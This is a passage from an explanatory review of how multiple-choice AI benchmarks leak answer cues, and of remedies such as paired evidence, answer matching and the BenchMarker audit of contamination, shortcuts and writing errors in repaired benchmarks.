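| Key found from structure and stem overlap | 64.4% | 43.8% |
| Key is the single longest option | 68.1% | 6.6% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the new questions are much better but still contain cues. The old and new sets share no questions, so this compares two ways of writing questions, not the same questions before and after editing.

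The last row suggests a source of one of the remaining cues. The key is the longest option only 6.6% of the time, so a solver can usually eliminate the longest option safely. If every question had a single longest option, a solver who eliminated it and guessed among the other three would score about 31% (93.4/3). Under the rules for questions that combine several sources, a single longest option is always wrong. It would be better for the key to be the longest option about as often as chance predicts.

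Word overlap with the stem also became more useful to the classifier after the repair. Adding it gained 7.4 points on the new questions but didn't help on the old ones, where length already gave away most of the answers. The repair left this cue in place because none of its limits restricts how many words the correct answer may share with the stem.

Language models' accuracy fell by 4.6 points on hard questions and 6.4 points on questions combining several sources, much less than the classifier's. This may be because the models already knew most of the answers and did not rely heavily on length.

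### Pairing questions so that the text can't help

Pairing makes a cue useless even if nobody has identified it, as in Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question that asks whether a breast tumor contains necrosis, or dead tissue. They pair two slides from different patients, one whose report records necrosis as present and one whose report records it as absent.

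Suppose something in the stem makes "present" seem likely:

| Solver | Slide with necrosis | Slide without necrosis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue and answers "present" | Right | Wrong | 50% |
| Avoids the cue and answers "absent" | Wrong | Right | 50% |
| Reads both slides correctly | Right | Right | 100% |

Even a solver that answers "present" at random 80% of the time has an 80% chance of being right on the first slide and a 20% chance on the second, so it still averages 50%. Giving credit only when both answers are right sharpens the contrast, because a solver that always gives the same answer then scores zero.

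If the question has four options, the text may still help a solver rule out the two that are wrong for both slides. Guessing between the other two would give an average score of 50%, so the baseline should be 50% rather than the usual 25%.

Pairing protects only against cues in the part of the question that stays the same. If all the slides with necrosis came from one hospital, a model could learn that hospital's staining colors. Zhang and colleagues therefore take both slides in a pair from the same hospital and the same type of cancer. They also note that even a perfect reader might not always change its answer, because the report describes the whole specimen and each slide shows only one section of it.

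When a question has no image or passage to swap, designers have to change the text itself, which can introduce a new cue. Sakaguchi and colleagues give an example from an older test, where lions ate zebras because "they" are predators in one sentence and because "they" are meaty in its twin. The words the two sentences share don't give away which animal "they" refers to, but a solver can still get both right by associating "predators" with lions and "meaty" with zebras.

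Filtering can also undo the benefit of pairing. AFLite often deleted one WinoGrande twin and kept the other, so cues in their shared wording no longer canceled out. About a third of the remaining questions have no twin according to Sakaguchi and colleagues, and slightly more than half according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Designers who use both methods can avoid this by keeping or deleting both twins together.

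The main difficulty with pairing is finding the second piece of evidence. This is practical for common findings with thousands of slides, but hard for a rare disease or a question about a unique historical photograph.

### Removing the options

If the options give away the answer, the designer can remove them. In *answer matching*, a model answers in its own words, and a second model compares that answer with the correct one to decide whether they mean the same thing. The second model therefore doesn't need to solve the problem itself.

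*Answer Matching* compared several grading methods using Scott's π, which, like Cohen's kappa, measures agreement beyond chance. It began with difficult math problems, where a program can reliably check written answers.

| Method | Agreement with the reliable check |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without the correct answer | 0.72 |
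| Asking whether each option is correct, one at a time | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In most disagreements for ordinary multiple choice, the model chose the right option but couldn't produce the right answer. Asking about options one at a time gave about the same overall accuracy as answer matching, but the two often disagreed about which questions the model had solved. A method can therefore give a plausible overall accuracy while measuring individual questions poorly.

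People used web searches and calculators to grade 800 written answers for each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The larger recent matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Multiple-choice results agreed much less well with the human grades.

Answer matching also cost no more than multiple choice in a comparison of 17 models. Models wrote longer responses when given answer options, often solving the problem first and then reconsidering when their answer wasn't listed. The matching model added little cost by comparison.

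The greater drawback is the loss of questions. Keeping only those that still have a single, specific answer when the options are removed more than halved the datasets and shifted them toward science and math. The researchers didn't test whether models could get undeserved credit by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

Removing the options removes cues that depend on them, such as the echo of the title in the *Hard Times* question. It doesn't help when the stem itself gives away the answer. A solver can answer "cow" to the audio question about the source of "the moo sound" without seeing the options, and a solver told that a tumor is moderately differentiated can write "grade 2". Removing the options doesn't help with fixed-label questions either, because anyone asked "Is there actually a dog in this picture?" knows that the choices are yes and no.

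### BenchMarker's audit of benchmarks and repairs

A repair that removes one fault can create another, so designers need to check for more than the fault they set out to fix. *BenchMarker* uses language models as judges to look for three types of flaw:

- *Contamination* means that the question is available online, where a model may have seen it in training. The tool searches Google for the stem and key, and GPT-5 checks whether the results contain the question.
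- A *shortcut* is present if models choose the key from the options alone but infer a different question from the real one. The tool takes a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- *Writing errors* are violations of the 19 rules that Tarrant and colleagues used for nursing exams. A separate prompt covers each rule, with three examples that break it and three that don't.

Several of the rules concern the stem. One question flagged for repetition reads, "In the morning you return to work, in the evening you?", and its key is "leave work". The shortcut check uses only the options, so a blind test is still needed to find stems that make an image unnecessary.

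The researchers compared the judges with 8,042 human judgments: 229 about contamination, 271 about shortcuts and 3,419 about writing errors in AI benchmarks, plus 4,123 existing labels for writing errors in university exams. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5 scored 0.44 for contamination and 0.61 for shortcuts. The best single judge of writing errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.53 on AI benchmarks but only 0.33 on the university exams. The judges are accurate enough to compare whole benchmarks, but an individual flag may well be wrong.

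The audit covered up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. It found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, and 23% of the questions in SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, contained shortcuts. Every HellaSwag question broke at least two writing rules. Questions from real student exams had fewer writing errors than questions written by online workers or language models, but they appeared online more often, partly because students share them as study aids.

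Ten models averaged 81% on contaminated questions and 76% on the others. They averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more writing rules and 83% on the rest. Removing the badly written questions moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing the same number at random. Removing the questions with shortcuts changed no ranks. These results are a reason to fix unclear wording first, at least in ordinary knowledge tests. Shortcuts may still do harm, because the tool excludes cases where a model inferred the right question, and the ten models differed so much in ability that their ranking was hard to change.

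The researchers then ran the tool on three repaired benchmarks and their originals:

| Benchmark | Questions with shortcuts | Writing rules broken per question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 31% | 42% | 78% |
| GoldenSwag (repaired) | 34% | 44% | 84% |
| MMLU | 12% | 12% | 79% |
| MMLU-Redux (repaired) | 13% | 12% | 81% |
| MMLU-Pro (repaired) | 12% | 15% | 63% |

Each repair did what its designers intended. MMLU-Redux corrected wrong keys and ambiguous questions. GoldenSwag reduced the share of questions with more than one correct answer from 18% to 4%, and the share with options of unequal length from 52% to 43%. But the share with mismatched grammar rose from 68% to 79%. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, so its filter probably kept a higher proportion of the questions that already had mismatched grammar, rather than introducing new errors.

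A language model wrote extra distractors for MMLU-Pro, which made it harder, but some of them were bad. The share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. One question is about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer key lists "zero", but a new distractor, "does not change", means the same thing, so a model that gets the physics right can still lose the point.

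The researchers asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a large Qwen model to rewrite TruthfulQA questions, giving each model a list of the errors the tool had found. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%. Only 26% to 32% of the rewritten questions had no errors, and 56% to 68% had at least one new error.

Some of the new errors may be false alarms. If each question had originally passed 14 of the 19 checks, and each judge wrongly flagged 5% of sound rewrites, about half of the rewritten questions would seem to have a new error. The researchers recommend repeating the audit after each round of repairs and advise against relying on the tool without human review.
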